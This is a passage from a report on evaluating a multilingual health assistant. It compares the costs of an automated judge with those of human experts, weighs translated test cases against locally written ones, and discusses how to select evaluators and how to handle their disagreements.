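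*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that evaluating 1,000 items costs $1,000 or more with human evaluators and $10 to $50 with an automated judge. Commey describes these as approximate ranges drawn from earlier studies, not measurements.

| Source | Human cost per item | Judge cost per item | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | $0.60 | $0.017 | Assumed time and wage for people; approximate judge cost |
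| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | $0.083 | $0.001 | Actual spending |
| Commey | $1 or more | $0.01 to $0.05 | Rule of thumb |
| Liu and colleagues | not given | $0.71 | Recorded tokens at list prices |
| The company (illustrative) | $12 | $0.02 | Invented example |

The ratio of human to automated cost depends mostly on who the human evaluators are and how long they take. The company's automated judge costs about as much as the one Lee and colleagues used, but the company's experts cost 20 times as much as their crowd evaluators, so the company's ratio is 600 to 1.

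None of these prices per item includes checking whether the judge can be trusted. The first judge Lee and colleagues chose agreed poorly with people (kappa 0.145). They rewrote its instructions, added examples and switched to a newer model, which raised kappa to 0.418, but they then had to check the judge again. They also had three people label another 300 items to study the remaining disagreements. At their rate of $0.60 an item, labeling those 300 items would cost $180, enough for more than 10,000 verdicts from the judge.

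A company working in several languages has to do this checking in each one. It needs a validation set of human-labeled answers to measure how well the judge does in that language. It also has to write and test the judge's instructions, and repeat some of the work when the judge changes.

### The break-even point

Let h be the human cost per answer, j the judge's cost per answer, and F the fixed cost of preparing the judge for one language. Evaluating N answers costs hN with people and F + jN with the judge. The two are equal when:

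N = F / (h − j)

The judge is cheaper above that number. F should include only costs that human evaluation would avoid. Evaluators need training and a translated rubric either way, because they also have to label the validation set. The formula compares prices and assumes that the judge will be accurate enough to use.

Suppose that, for each language, the company pays its experts $2,400 to label 200 answers and spends $3,000 on set-up (50 hours at $60 an hour). F is then $5,400, and the break-even point is 5,400 / 11.98, or about 451 answers. For the planned 1,000 answers, the judge would cost $5,420 per language instead of $12,000, saving about $39,500 across all six languages in the first round.

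| Illustrative case | Fixed cost | Human cost per answer | Judge cost per answer | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's plan | $5,400 | $12 | $0.02 | 451 |
| Judge's token cost triples | $5,400 | $12 | $0.06 | 452 |
| 400 labelled answers instead of 200 | $7,800 | $12 | $0.02 | 651 |
| Experts cost $100 an hour | $7,000 | $20 | $0.02 | 350 |
| Crowd evaluators at $0.60 an answer | $3,120 | $0.60 | $0.02 | 5,379 |
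| Experts recheck 30% of the judge's verdicts | $5,400 | $12 | $3.62 | 644 |

Tripling the token cost raises the break-even point by about one answer, while doubling the validation set raises it by 200. The company therefore has little reason to choose a weaker judge to save on tokens. If a model that costs five times as much requires ten fewer human labels, the company saves $120 on labels and spends $80 more to judge 1,000 answers.

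Cheap human labour raises the break-even point. With crowd evaluators, the validation set costs only $120, but using the judge saves $0.58 per answer, so recovering the $3,000 set-up cost takes more than 5,000 answers.

The row with rechecking may be the most realistic for some languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* notes that a judge saves less when it handles the language poorly or when people must verify its verdicts. If experts had to recheck half of the Telugu verdicts, the judge would break even at about 903 answers and save only about $580 on a round of 1,000.

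### Small languages and repeated rounds

If the company had only 300 Telugu answers to evaluate, experts could evaluate all of them for $3,600, while the judge would cost $5,406. The experts have to label 200 of the answers anyway to validate the judge, so using it for the other 100 saves only $1,200, which is less than the set-up cost. Expert evaluation would still be slightly cheaper for the 384 answers needed for a margin of error of 3 points. HealthBench has an average of about 13 conversations in each of its less common languages. Two experts could evaluate those for $156, and a separate validation set would make no sense.

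Reusing set-up work from other languages lowers the break-even point, but it cannot fall below 200 answers, because people label that many in any case. If adapting an existing judge to Telugu cost $500 instead of $3,000, the break-even point would fall to 242 answers.

Repeated rounds help much more. If the company evaluates 300 Telugu answers in each monthly release and its first validation still applies, the judge becomes cheaper than human evaluation during the second round. If the company evaluates 1,000 answers a month in one language, human evaluation costs $144,000 a year, while a judge that it validates once costs $5,640.

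The judge's cost then depends mainly on how often the company has to pay for new labels. With 200 new labels every month, the judge would cost $32,040 a year, of which only $240 is for its verdicts. To check a new judge model, the company can spend $4 to run it on the 200 answers that already have labels, unless it also used those answers to improve the judge's instructions, in which case it needs new labels.

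### When the judge costs dollars per answer

Token costs start to matter when a judge needs many steps. Without caching, the 20-step judge described above costs $10.50 per answer, so it saves only $1.50 per answer and the break-even point rises to 3,600 answers. Caching lowers the cost to $1.95 per answer and the break-even point to about 537 answers.

At these prices, if all the text this judge reads is in Telugu and needs 1.94 times as many tokens as English, the cost without caching rises to about $20 an answer. That is more than the experts charge, so the judge never breaks even. With caching, the judge would cost about $3.80 an answer and break even at roughly 657 answers.

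An answer that takes a judge 20 steps to check may also take people much longer than 6 minutes. If each of the two experts needed half an hour, the human cost would be $60 an answer. The 200 validation labels would cost $12,000, bringing the fixed cost to $15,000, but even the judge without caching would break even in English at about 303 answers. The company should therefore time its experts on the same task, including any time spent looking up sources, before choosing an expensive judge.

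## Preparing test cases: translating them or writing them in each language

Before evaluators or a judge can start work in Telugu, the company needs Telugu questions to ask the assistant. Suppose it already has 1,000 test cases in English. It can translate them into the other five languages, pay people in each place to write new ones, or do something in between. The cost figures so far don't include this work.

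### From machine translation to local authorship

A test case might have an American parent write that a four-year-old has a fever of 102 degrees and has had some Tylenol, and ask whether to call 911. A machine can translate this into grammatical French that no French parent would write. People in France measure fevers in Celsius, and a fever of 102 degrees Celsius is impossible. A native speaker correcting the translation would change the figure to 38.9, and a human translator probably would too, but both would normally keep the American setting, including Tylenol and 911.

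Adaptation goes further, replacing Tylenol with Doliprane, a French brand of the same drug, and 911 with 15, the French number for medical emergencies. The evaluators' notes on what a good answer contains have to change too, or a reply that correctly recommends calling 15 would lose marks. Even then, the case remains an American parent's question. A parent in France might ask instead whether to call SOS Médecins, a service that sends doctors to people's homes, and only a local writer is likely to think of that.

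The costs in the table are illustrative and assume short messages, one rubric for all cases and pay of $60 an hour. They also assume that each case takes 3 minutes if a machine translation is only corrected, 10 if it is corrected and adapted, 15 if the case is translated from scratch, and 30 if a new case is written with notes.

| Method | Cost per case | 1,000 cases | What stays comparable across languages | What is lost |
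|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | $0.02 | $20 | The questions, where the translation is right | Natural wording and local setting; errors go unnoticed |
| Machine translation, corrected | $3 | $3,000 | The questions | Local setting, some natural wording |
| Human translation | $15 | $15,000 | The questions | Local setting |
| Adaptation | $10 | $10,000 | The medical problem, but not every detail | Questions that only local people ask |
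| Local authorship | $30 | $30,000 | The rubric and the release bar | Direct comparison between languages |

Adaptation costs less than human translation here because it starts from a machine translation. In a language that machines translate badly, correcting that draft could take longer than translating from scratch. Writing 1,000 cases in each of five languages would cost $150,000, about twice what the evaluators charge for a full round in all six languages. But the company can reuse the cases for each release, and over 12 monthly rounds, $30,000 for one language comes to $2,500 a round.

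### How well translated tests match human judgements

The main evidence for writing test cases locally comes from *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers at Alibaba and several universities. They searched 370,000 papers from 2021 to 2024 and found 2,024 that contained benchmarks in languages other than English. About 61% of the benchmarks used text originally in the target language, and 13% used human translations. Only 4.5% were about health.

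Wu and colleagues then ranked 30 models by their scores on each of several benchmarks and compared each ranking with the one on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. The table shows some of their results for Chinese. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in English on subjects from law to medicine, and CMMLU is a similar set taken from Chinese exams.

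| Benchmark | Source of the Chinese questions | Correlation with human votes |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Google Translate | 0.473 |
| Global MMLU | Human translators | 0.487 |
| CMMLU | Chinese exams | 0.682 |
| ARC (science) | Google Translate | 0.818 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | Translation from English | 0.855 |

The local exam questions in CMMLU matched the human votes better than either translation of MMLU. This evidence is useful but comes from one language and 30 models. With so few models, the 95% range is roughly 0.43 to 0.84 for CMMLU and 0.14 to 0.71 for the machine-translated MMLU. CMMLU and MMLU also contain different questions, so the gap may partly reflect their content.

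The translated science and mathematics tests did better still. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends less on language, so these questions still work well after translation. Human translation improved only slightly on Google Translate, by less than 0.03 in each of the five languages they compared. For this kind of test, the choice of questions seems to matter more than the quality of the translation.

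That probably holds for health questions too, although Chatbot Arena votes measure general preference, not medical quality. A question about how much medicine a child of a given weight can take should translate well, but one about what a person with diabetes should eat at a wedding would need local knowledge.

Wu and colleagues also estimate that the benchmarks cost more than $11 million to make, assuming $0.10 per example. An expert paid $60 an hour earns $0.10 in six seconds, so this estimate can't be used to predict the cost of medical cases.

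### Questions tied to one culture

Cohere's *Global MMLU* is a human-checked version of MMLU in 42 languages. Singh and colleagues introduced it in a 2024 paper, for which they also had people mark which of the original questions depend on cultural knowledge. They found that 28% did. Of the questions that required geographic knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. Models ranked differently on the full set of questions than on the culturally sensitive ones alone.

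This helps explain why better translation has such a small effect. A flawless Swahili translation of a question about American law still tests knowledge of American law. Slator's *What AI Translation Can Do to Improve Multilingual LLM Evaluation* reports that researchers at Cohere and Google therefore recommend writing prompts in the target language where possible, and otherwise documenting how the translation was made and how good it is.

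The company can use the same labelling method. Two people could go through its 1,000 English cases and mark those whose best answer depends on local drugs, food, laws or health services. If each person spent a minute per case, this would be a one-time cost of $2,000.

### How Indian experts wrote IndQA

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test written from scratch by 261 experts from across India, including journalists, scholars and artists. The test has 2,278 questions, an average of about 190 in each of 12 languages, including Hindi and Telugu. The questions cover ten areas of Indian culture and daily life, such as food, law and religion, but medicine is not one of them.

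The experts wrote each question in an Indian language and added an English translation so that others could check it. They also wrote an ideal answer and a list of criteria, with more important criteria worth more points. Other experts reviewed the material until they were satisfied. A second model scores each answer against the criteria, much as in HealthBench.

One of the 12 languages is Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians use. A translated test can easily miss it, because translators tend to produce pure Hindi. If the company's users write in Hinglish, its Hindi test cases should include some Hinglish messages.

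The company should not select questions the way OpenAI did. OpenAI tried each question on its strongest models and kept only those that most of the models failed to answer acceptably. This method leaves room to measure progress, but it distorts the share of acceptable answers, as the translation contest's choice of passages would. An assistant that handles 90% of real questions well could fail most of a test built this way.

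OpenAI also warns against using IndQA to compare languages, since each has different questions. This limitation matters less for the company, which needs to know whether Hindi and Telugu each reach 85%, not which scores higher. But it still has to keep the questions similarly difficult. If the Telugu writers prefer unusual illnesses and the Hindi writers prefer common colds, 85% will be much harder to reach in Telugu. Giving writers in each language the same list of topics, weighted by how often users ask about them, would reduce the problem.

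### Translating prompts and tools

Vij and colleagues concluded that literal translation was insufficient after the institutes in their safety exercise translated more than 6,000 prompts from English. For example, English names left in the translated prompts mixed two languages and made the safety tests less effective. Other prompts referred to Japanese media figures, who may be unfamiliar to readers elsewhere. Ideally, they write, someone would rewrite every prompt for its target culture, though even that would not guarantee equivalent tests.

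A later exercise by the same network tested AI agents, which act by calling tools such as a program that reads a file or sends a payment. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that translating the tasks into eight languages was fairly straightforward but translating the tools was harder. Some words in a tool's code are there for people to read, while others have to match words elsewhere in the program. The participants had to discuss which parts to change, and agreed to follow programmers' usual practice in each language as far as possible.

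A badly translated tool can therefore make a capable agent fail. In this exercise, evaluators marked a task "not applicable" if a technical failure made it impossible to tell whether the agent would have acted safely. But Seah and colleagues define the pass rate as passes divided by all tasks, including these, so a broken tool would lower an agent's safety score even if the agent did nothing unsafe.

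*SEATauBench* (2026) separates these effects better. It tests agents in five Southeast Asian languages under four conditions, which vary how much of the material (conversation, tool descriptions and background information) is in the local language. The underlying operations stay the same, so the scores remain comparable. Performance generally fell as more of the material was localized, and the ranking of models shifted. A team that translates only the conversation may therefore overestimate an agent that will have to work with local records and tools.

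Some of the drop in scores on any translated test may come from the translation itself. LILT's *Beyond Translation* (2026) attributes about 20 percentage points of the gap between languages on one agent test to faults in the translated tasks. The test had 165 tasks in each of five languages, including Hindi. LILT sells translation services, so it has a reason to emphasize these faults, but even half that effect could determine whether a system meets the required score.

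### Why English results are not enough

The company would be taking a risk if it avoided this work by testing thoroughly in English and assuming that the other languages are a little worse. Recent tests of voice agents, which complete tasks through spoken conversation, show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

One such test is *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), introduced for the software company ServiceNow. A simulated caller asks the agent to do something, such as rebook a flight. Each of the 213 scenarios has exactly one correct outcome, a particular final state of a database (ServiceNow, *EVA-Bench Data 2.0*, 2026), so the outcome can stay the same when the language changes.

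ServiceNow adapts the scenarios by changing names, places, email addresses and phone numbers. In the French version of one, the caller Marcus Chen becomes Éric Nicolas and gets a French phone number. These changes are not enough for the 83 scenarios about personnel matters in healthcare, which depend on American rules such as the law on family and medical leave.

*EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual* (Bogavelli, 2026) announced the multilingual version of EVA-Bench in December 2026. *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (Le Fil IA, 2026), an AI-written summary of the announcement, reports results for six systems in nine languages. All six did worse in other languages than in English. The share of tasks completed accurately on the first attempt fell by 17 points on average, and the share of conversations that met the standard for user experience fell by 11. Accuracy fell by 35 points in Japanese, 26 in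 Korean and 6 in German. The systems ranked differently in other languages, so the best system in English may be the wrong choice elsewhere.

Individual results vary widely around these averages. Of the 384 differences from English that ServiceNow measured, 153 (about 40%) were significantly negative. The rest were either positive or too small or uncertain to count as clear drops.

The gap also depends on the test. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) ran 4,500 calls with five voice systems and had native speakers review the material. Task completion in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi was within 3.2 points of English. It was 8.4 points lower than English in Mandarin and 14.7 points lower in Korean, about half the Korean drop on EVA-Bench. The systems more often missed a response in Korean and more often interrupted the caller in Mandarin.

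The company's assistant works in writing, so it would avoid errors in recognizing or producing speech. But *MTVA-Bench* (2026), which uses text to test only the language model inside a voice agent, also found large drops. One model scored more than 20 points lower in Tamil than in English, and another scored 30 points lower in Marathi than in English. These results are for individual models, and a stronger one might do much better.

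The company also cannot predict the gap from how much text a language has, so it has to test each language. Japanese is in the highest class of the resource scale described earlier, yet it had the largest drop on EVA-Bench, while Hindi, a class lower, stayed close to English in the study by Ray and colleagues.

### A procedure for the company

By mixing methods, the company can compare languages to some extent and still include local questions. After labelling its English cases, it could prepare 1,000 cases for each of the other five languages as follows.

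| Type of case (illustrative) | Cases | Cost per case | Cost per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question everywhere, machine translation with correction | 500 | $3 | $1,500 |
| Same medical problem, adapted to the country | 200 | $10 | $2,000 |
| Written locally | 300 | $30 | $9,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | | $12,500 |

Preparing the cases in all five languages would cost $62,500. The 500 common cases should cover questions that have the same best answer everywhere, such as how to recognize the signs of a stroke. The 200 adapted cases cover problems that occur everywhere but whose answers need a local emergency number, drug name or clinic. For the remaining 300, local health workers should write questions that people in their area ask. The Hindi and Telugu writers can share facts about Indian medicines and services.

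The company can compare languages directly only on the 500 common cases, but it needs all 1,000 for the release decision, with each type weighted by its share of real use. Suppose the assistant gets 90% of the common and adapted cases right in Swahili but only 70% of the local ones. The plain average is 84%, just below the bar. If local questions make up 15% of real use, rather than the 30% they make up in the test set, the weighted score is 87%, which passes. The company should estimate that share before it sees the results. It should also report the 70% separately in any case, because an overall pass would hide a serious weakness.

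A native speaker should read each translated case before looking at the English and rewrite anything a real user would not say. They should then compare the two versions, paying particular attention to ages, doses, units and words such as "not", and then check whether the notes for evaluators still describe a good answer. If the notes have to change, the case should be grouped with the adapted cases. Someone with medical knowledge should approve changes to medical content, and a second native speaker should check a random sample of 100 cases. If the second speaker finds more than a few faults, the whole set needs another review.

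The first results will reveal more faults in the test cases. ServiceNow ran three models on every English scenario and checked whether the model or the scenario was at fault wherever any model scored zero. The company testing the assistant can do the same with common cases that the assistant passes in English but fails in another language. If it passes 90% of the 500 common cases in English and 80% in Telugu, there are at least 50 such cases, and rechecking 50 at 3 minutes each costs $150. If 20 are faulty, removing them raises the Telugu score on the common cases from 80% to 83%.

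The company should recheck a similar share of the cases that the assistant passed, because a bad translation can also make a question easier, and looking for faults only among the failures would push the score up. The company should also keep the cases private. Wu and colleagues warn that test questions in a model's training data inflate its scores, and that this effect can spread from one language to another.

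## Choosing human evaluators and measuring how far they disagree

The company will check its judge against human labels, so any errors in the labels will carry over into later results. A judge that repeats a careless evaluator's mistakes will agree closely with that evaluator's labels, even though both are wrong. The value of the check therefore depends largely on who gives the labels and what the team does when evaluators disagree.

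### Language, place, expertise and similarity to users

Evaluators of health advice need several kinds of knowledge, and each helps them notice different faults.

| Qualification | A fault that someone without it could miss (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Fluency in the language | A missing "not" in a warning about a dose |
| Knowledge of the dialect | Formal wording that many users would not understand |
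| Residence in the country | An ambulance number that works only abroad |
| Medical training | A drug that is unsafe in pregnancy |
| Similarity to the users | A diet that most of them could not afford |

Few people have all five qualifications, and some of them conflict. A doctor who trained in English may not notice a technical term that would puzzle a patient. A Telugu-speaking doctor in London may be easier to hire than one in rural Andhra Pradesh, but may not know which medicines a village clinic stocks. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* notes that the scarcity of experts makes automated evaluation most tempting in the languages where it may be least reliable.

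Even a careful project has to compromise on its choice of evaluators. In *Pluralis v0.1*, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested how AI models answer questions about pictures in six Asian countries. Three bilingual people who had lived in the relevant country evaluated each answer. But all nine evaluators of the Korean-language answers were research partners on the project, eight of them were graduate students, and their median age was 27. All four Hindi evaluators were Hindu. Neither group was a cross-section of the people who speak its language.

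Dialect can be just as hard to cover. In the government exercise described by Vij and colleagues, one person evaluated all the Farsi answers. The Farsi team recommended cross-checks that include speakers of Dari and Tajik, the related varieties spoken in Afghanistan and Tajikistan. It also noted that the prompts used formal Farsi, whereas people might well chat with an AI system in informal Farsi, which is very different.

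Current residence can be a poor guide to someone's cultural background. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, recommend recording the country of birth or longest residence instead, because recent migrants may still hold the values they grew up with. But current residence matters more for knowledge of health services. Someone who left Hyderabad 15 years ago may share the users' values and still recommend a service that has closed. The company should therefore ask evaluators where they live now as well as their country of birth or longest residence.

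The company can also divide the qualifications among several people. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a study of whether AI answers are safe for children, used three local evaluators in each country to assess cultural fit and consulted a child psychologist separately. The company could have a doctor check the medical content and a local reader check whether the advice is clear and practical. Because they are answering different questions, disagreement between them would not show that either is unreliable. To measure reliability, the company would need two doctors, or two local readers, to judge some of the same answers.

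### When the evaluators' setting does not match the test

The Cantonese part of the government exercise shows why a language alone does not define an audience. Cantonese has more than 85 million native speakers, mostly in southern China, and no standard written form. The Canadian team used Hong Kong Cantonese in traditional characters for the prompts, and adapted names and copyright terms to Hong Kong usage. But it evaluated the answers according to the laws and culture relevant to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada.

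As a result, some prompts no longer tested anything. One was meant to test whether a model would help a user infringe the copyright of the poet T. S. Eliot, who died in 1965. Canadian copyright in Eliot's work expired on January 1, 2016, after the 50-year term that the law then set, so a model that helped copy *The Waste Land* would not be helping anyone infringe copyright in Canada. An evaluator who rejected the answer for infringement would be wrong about Canadian law, while accepting it would credit the model with a safeguard that the prompt never tested. The prompt would also fail in Hong Kong, which protects works for 50 years after the author's death, but it would still work in Britain, where the period is 70 years.

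Such prompts can change a release decision. Suppose 60 of the company's 1,000 Telugu cases are invalid and evaluators mark all 60 answers acceptable. If 790 of the other 940 answers are acceptable, the true rate is 84%, but the reported rate is 85%, which meets the bar.

The company can prevent this by describing the audience in one sentence before anyone writes a prompt, such as "Telugu speakers living in India who use Indian health services". The test cases, rubric and evaluators should all match that description. A Telugu speaker in New Jersey could still check the language, but might not notice that advice to call 911 is wrong for India.

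### Mistakes, unclear rubrics and different values

Evaluators can disagree because one of them made a mistake, because the rubric is unclear, or because they hold different values, and each cause calls for a different response.

Mistakes are common even on easy questions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd workers label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. The workers failed 11.6% of the check questions, on which all but one or two people in an earlier group had agreed. Because a few people had dissented, some of these failures may have been reasonable readings. Giving evaluators a few answers a second time, without showing them their first verdicts, can reveal mistakes, since a difference in values is unlikely to explain why someone reverses their own verdict. In the government exercise, four Korean reviewers often disagreed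 with one another, and some also changed their own verdicts on a second look.

An unclear rubric causes disagreement that better evaluators cannot remove. The Cantonese evaluator followed the guidelines strictly and had to accept an answer that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure, because it included a warning. Under the same guidelines, answers about tracing digital art were rejected because they lacked a warning, even though they gave no harmful steps. When judging similar answers about disabling copyright protection, the French evaluator thought the details were specific enough to act on, but the English evaluator did not.

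*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports an extreme case of disagreement. A non-expert and a professional annotation team sorted 90 items into categories using only the abstracts of research papers, and agreed on 41% to 44% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.17. The difference in expertise may have contributed, but the paper also attributes the disagreement to the categories. It proposes using fewer categories, with conditions that people can check, and requiring a minimum kappa between human annotators before testing any automated judge.

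The wording of a question can matter as much as the categories. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked people to rate how harmful AI-generated images were to themselves and to others, on a scale from 0 to 4. *Just a strange pic* (2025) compared answers to the same two questions and found that Latinx evaluators' ratings averaged 0.81 for harm to themselves and 1.20 for harm to others. The size of this gap differed between men and women. A health rubric should therefore specify whether "acceptable" means acceptable to the evaluator or to a typical user.

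Parrish and colleagues reduced one source of confusion by asking evaluators about safety and cultural fit separately. Giving someone a clock is physically harmless, but in Chinese-speaking cultures the phrase for it sounds like attending a funeral. If a single question covered both safety and cultural fit, one evaluator might reject advice to give a clock while another accepted it, even though both understood the advice the same way.

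### How much qualified people disagree

Experts can disagree substantially even with a fixed rubric. In *RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026), ten experts scored AI-written revisions of the entry requirements for clinical trials from 0 to 4. Weighted kappa between experts ranged from 0.53 to 0.82. Weighted kappa treats a near miss as partial agreement, so this range is not comparable with the plain kappa of 0.51 between the Japanese physicians described earlier. The range is also uncertain because the experts gave only 200 ratings to 160 items, so at least 120 items were scored by just one expert.

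Agreement also varies between countries. Parrish and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa but can handle any number of evaluators and missing verdicts.

| Evaluators | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Bangladesh and Singapore | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Taiwan, Pakistan and India | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| Korea, English prompts | above 0.9 |
| Korea, Korean prompts | about 0.5 |

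Different people evaluated the two sets, so the Korean result does not prove that Korean prompts are harder to evaluate. High agreement can also mislead, since people with similar backgrounds may overlook the same problems.

### Differences between countries and groups

Two datasets provide evidence about how ratings differ between groups. In DICES (2023), people in the United States and India rated the safety of 990 chatbot conversations, with about 50 ratings per conversation. In PRISM (2024), about 1,300 people born in 69 countries rated their own conversations, which makes it harder to separate differences between people from differences between conversations.

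Saakyan and colleagues analysed these two datasets and six others. They grouped countries into cultural zones based on a worldwide survey of values and tested whether an evaluator's zone helped predict their safety ratings. It did in six of the eight datasets, even after they accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. But adding the zone reduced the unexplained variation between evaluators by only about 5% on average. People from the same zone still differ widely, so one Kenyan evaluator cannot represent Kenyan users.

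They also estimated how often a panel from the wrong places would miss a problem. They sorted people into four broad groups according to their countries' values and looked for items that a majority of exactly one group would probably call unsafe. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items qualified. A group needed only three ratings to count, so some of these cases rest on thin evidence. An item qualifies if two of three people in one group call it unsafe and none of three in another do. With a stricter threshold that excludes such cases, the share fell to about 3%.

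### When to use a majority vote

A majority vote works well when a question has one correct answer and evaluators make mistakes independently. If each evaluator correctly judges 90% of dosing instructions, a majority of three will be right 97% of the time. The improvement disappears if all three learned the same outdated guideline. A vote can also be wrong when one evaluator knows more than the others. If a pharmacist spots a dangerous drug interaction that two general practitioners missed, the team should check the claim instead of counting votes.

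When values differ, the result of a vote can depend on whom the team recruited. In one example from Saakyan and colleagues, all five people from a group with more traditional values objected to a comment attacking the Catholic Church, and none of the eight people from a more secular group did. A pooled vote would clear the comment by 8 to 5. In a second example, 11 of 15 people in one group and 1 of 5 in the other called a comment about homosexuality in Uganda harmful. The pooled vote is 12 to 8 for harmful, but if the two groups had equal weight, only 47% would call it harmful.

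The same problem can arise when evaluating a health assistant. Suppose 15% of its Hindi users are Muslim, and an answer about when to take diabetes tablets ignores fasting during Ramadan. If only Muslim evaluators notice, a randomly chosen panel of three will reject the answer by majority vote only 6% of the time, because at least two members would have to be Muslim. The advice could be dangerous for many of the people who receive it.

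For topics like this, the company should recruit several evaluators from each affected group and report their verdicts separately. It should also decide in advance which objections are enough to fail an answer. A health risk to one group should be enough even if most evaluators see no problem, but an answer shouldn't fail merely because its advice sounds unfamiliar to one evaluator.

### How many evaluators per answer

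The company plans to have two evaluators judge each answer. For the same pay, it could use twice as many answers and have one evaluator judge each. To compare these plans, it needs to know how much of the variation in verdicts comes from the answers and how much from the evaluators.

If acceptable is 1 and unacceptable is 0, and 90% of verdicts are acceptances, the total variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The part that comes from evaluators is half the rate at which two of them disagree about the same answer. If they disagree on 9% of answers, that part is 0.045, which leaves 0.045 for real differences between answers. This corresponds to a kappa of 0.5, close to that of the Japanese physicians. The margin of error for the overall acceptance rate is then:

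margin = 1.96 × √(A / n + E / (n × k))

Here, A is the variance between answers, E is the variance between evaluators, n is the number of answers, and k is the number of evaluators per answer.

| Plan for one language (illustrative) | Evaluators' pay | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers, one evaluator each | $6,000 | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 answers, two evaluators each | $12,000 | 1.6 points |
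| 2,000 answers, one evaluator each | $12,000 | 1.3 points |
| 667 answers, three evaluators each | $12,000 | 1.9 points |

A verdict on a new answer therefore improves the estimate more than a second opinion on an answer already judged. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a similar result by Dorner and Hardt, which holds for large budgets and certain kinds of yes-or-no comparison. But each new test case costs an average of $12.50 to prepare under the plan in the previous section. With an extra $6,000, the company could buy a second opinion on all 1,000 answers, or prepare about 324 new cases and have one person judge each. Either would give a margin of 1.6 points. The new cases are the better investment if they will be used in many releases.

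A second evaluator also makes the labels more reliable for checking the company's judge on individual answers, where a single evaluator's mistake would count against a judge that was right. With the variances above, real differences between answers account for 50% of the variation in single verdicts, 67% in the average of two and 75% in the average of three. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found the same pattern in essay scoring, where adding a second person brought the largest gain. A second evaluator helps to catch dangerous advice too. If each evaluator independently misses one danger in five, both will miss only one in 25.

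Other studies arrive at different numbers of ratings per item because they have different goals. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which used crowd workers to check explanations of what a neural network's parts detect, found that two people per item worked best for most budgets. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item can be worthwhile when comparing two models. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) found that the best number depends on the data and the measure. One rating per item was enough to measure simple accuracy on a set of social media comments, but DICES needed 40 to 100 for measures of how closely a model matches the whole spread of human opinion. The company's overall acceptance rate is a simple average, so it needs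 large panels only for topics on which groups are likely to differ.

### Spreading the work among more people

The formula above leaves out the error that arises because some evaluators are stricter than others. Judging more answers does not reduce this error if the same few people judge them all. Suppose evaluators' acceptance rates typically vary by 4 percentage points around the average. If two people each judge all 1,000 answers, the margin of error grows from 1.6 to about 5.8 points. If ten people share those 2,000 verdicts, the margin is about 3 points, for the same hourly pay.

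Pandita and colleagues show that ignoring who gave each rating can be misleading. They simulated comparisons between two models and calculated p-values, which measure how easily chance alone could produce a difference as large as the one observed. With 5,000 ratings from DICES, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when they ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when they took it into account. For the social media comments, taking it into account raised the number of ratings needed to detect the difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

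### Pilot rounds, second readers and blind verdicts

A pilot round can supply the numbers for these calculations. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) describes the D-study, a method from educational and psychological testing that uses a small trial to estimate each source of variation and predict the error of larger designs. The company could have ten evaluators judge the same 30 answers in each language, at a cost of $1,800. About half of these answers should be poor, since kappa is unstable when almost everything is acceptable. Because ordinary answers will be a different mix, the company will have to estimate their disagreement rate from the first part of the main round. The pilot is too small to measure differences of a few points in strictness, but it should expose confusing criteria while they are still easy to fix.

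Evaluators can also take a test before they start. In *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), 32 people classified research papers after scoring at least 95% on a 100-item test. Two people classified each paper, and a third settled any disagreement. The first two agreed 90% of the time on the main question, with a kappa of 0.87. Measured agreement could be too high, because the calculation counted a pair as agreeing whenever the disagreement log had no entry for it. Classifying papers is also a more factual task than judging advice.

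The company can use a third reader in the same way, but should keep the original verdicts and record why they differed. If the cause was a mistake, the third reader corrects the label. If the rubric was unclear, someone should rewrite it and have evaluators judge the affected answers again. If the evaluators hold different values, both verdicts should stay on record.

Evaluators should give their verdicts without seeing the judge's. When Schroeder and colleagues showed crowd workers a model's suggested labels first, the workers often adopted them, which changed the overall distribution of labels and made the model look more accurate when scored against those labels. Workers in the main experiment also took longer with suggestions, averaging 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, although an extra question about the suggestions may explain some of the difference.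 Doctors might be harder to sway than crowd workers labelling themes, but the company has no reason to take the risk.

In the government exercise, evaluators could see both the judge's verdict and which model had written the answer. Vij and colleagues' discrepancy rates may therefore be too low, and the Japanese team recommended hiding this information in future. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) used such a procedure, in which four people labelled 168 images after seeing only the image and a reference explanation, with no automatic score. They agreed only moderately, and seeing scores could easily have hidden their disagreement.

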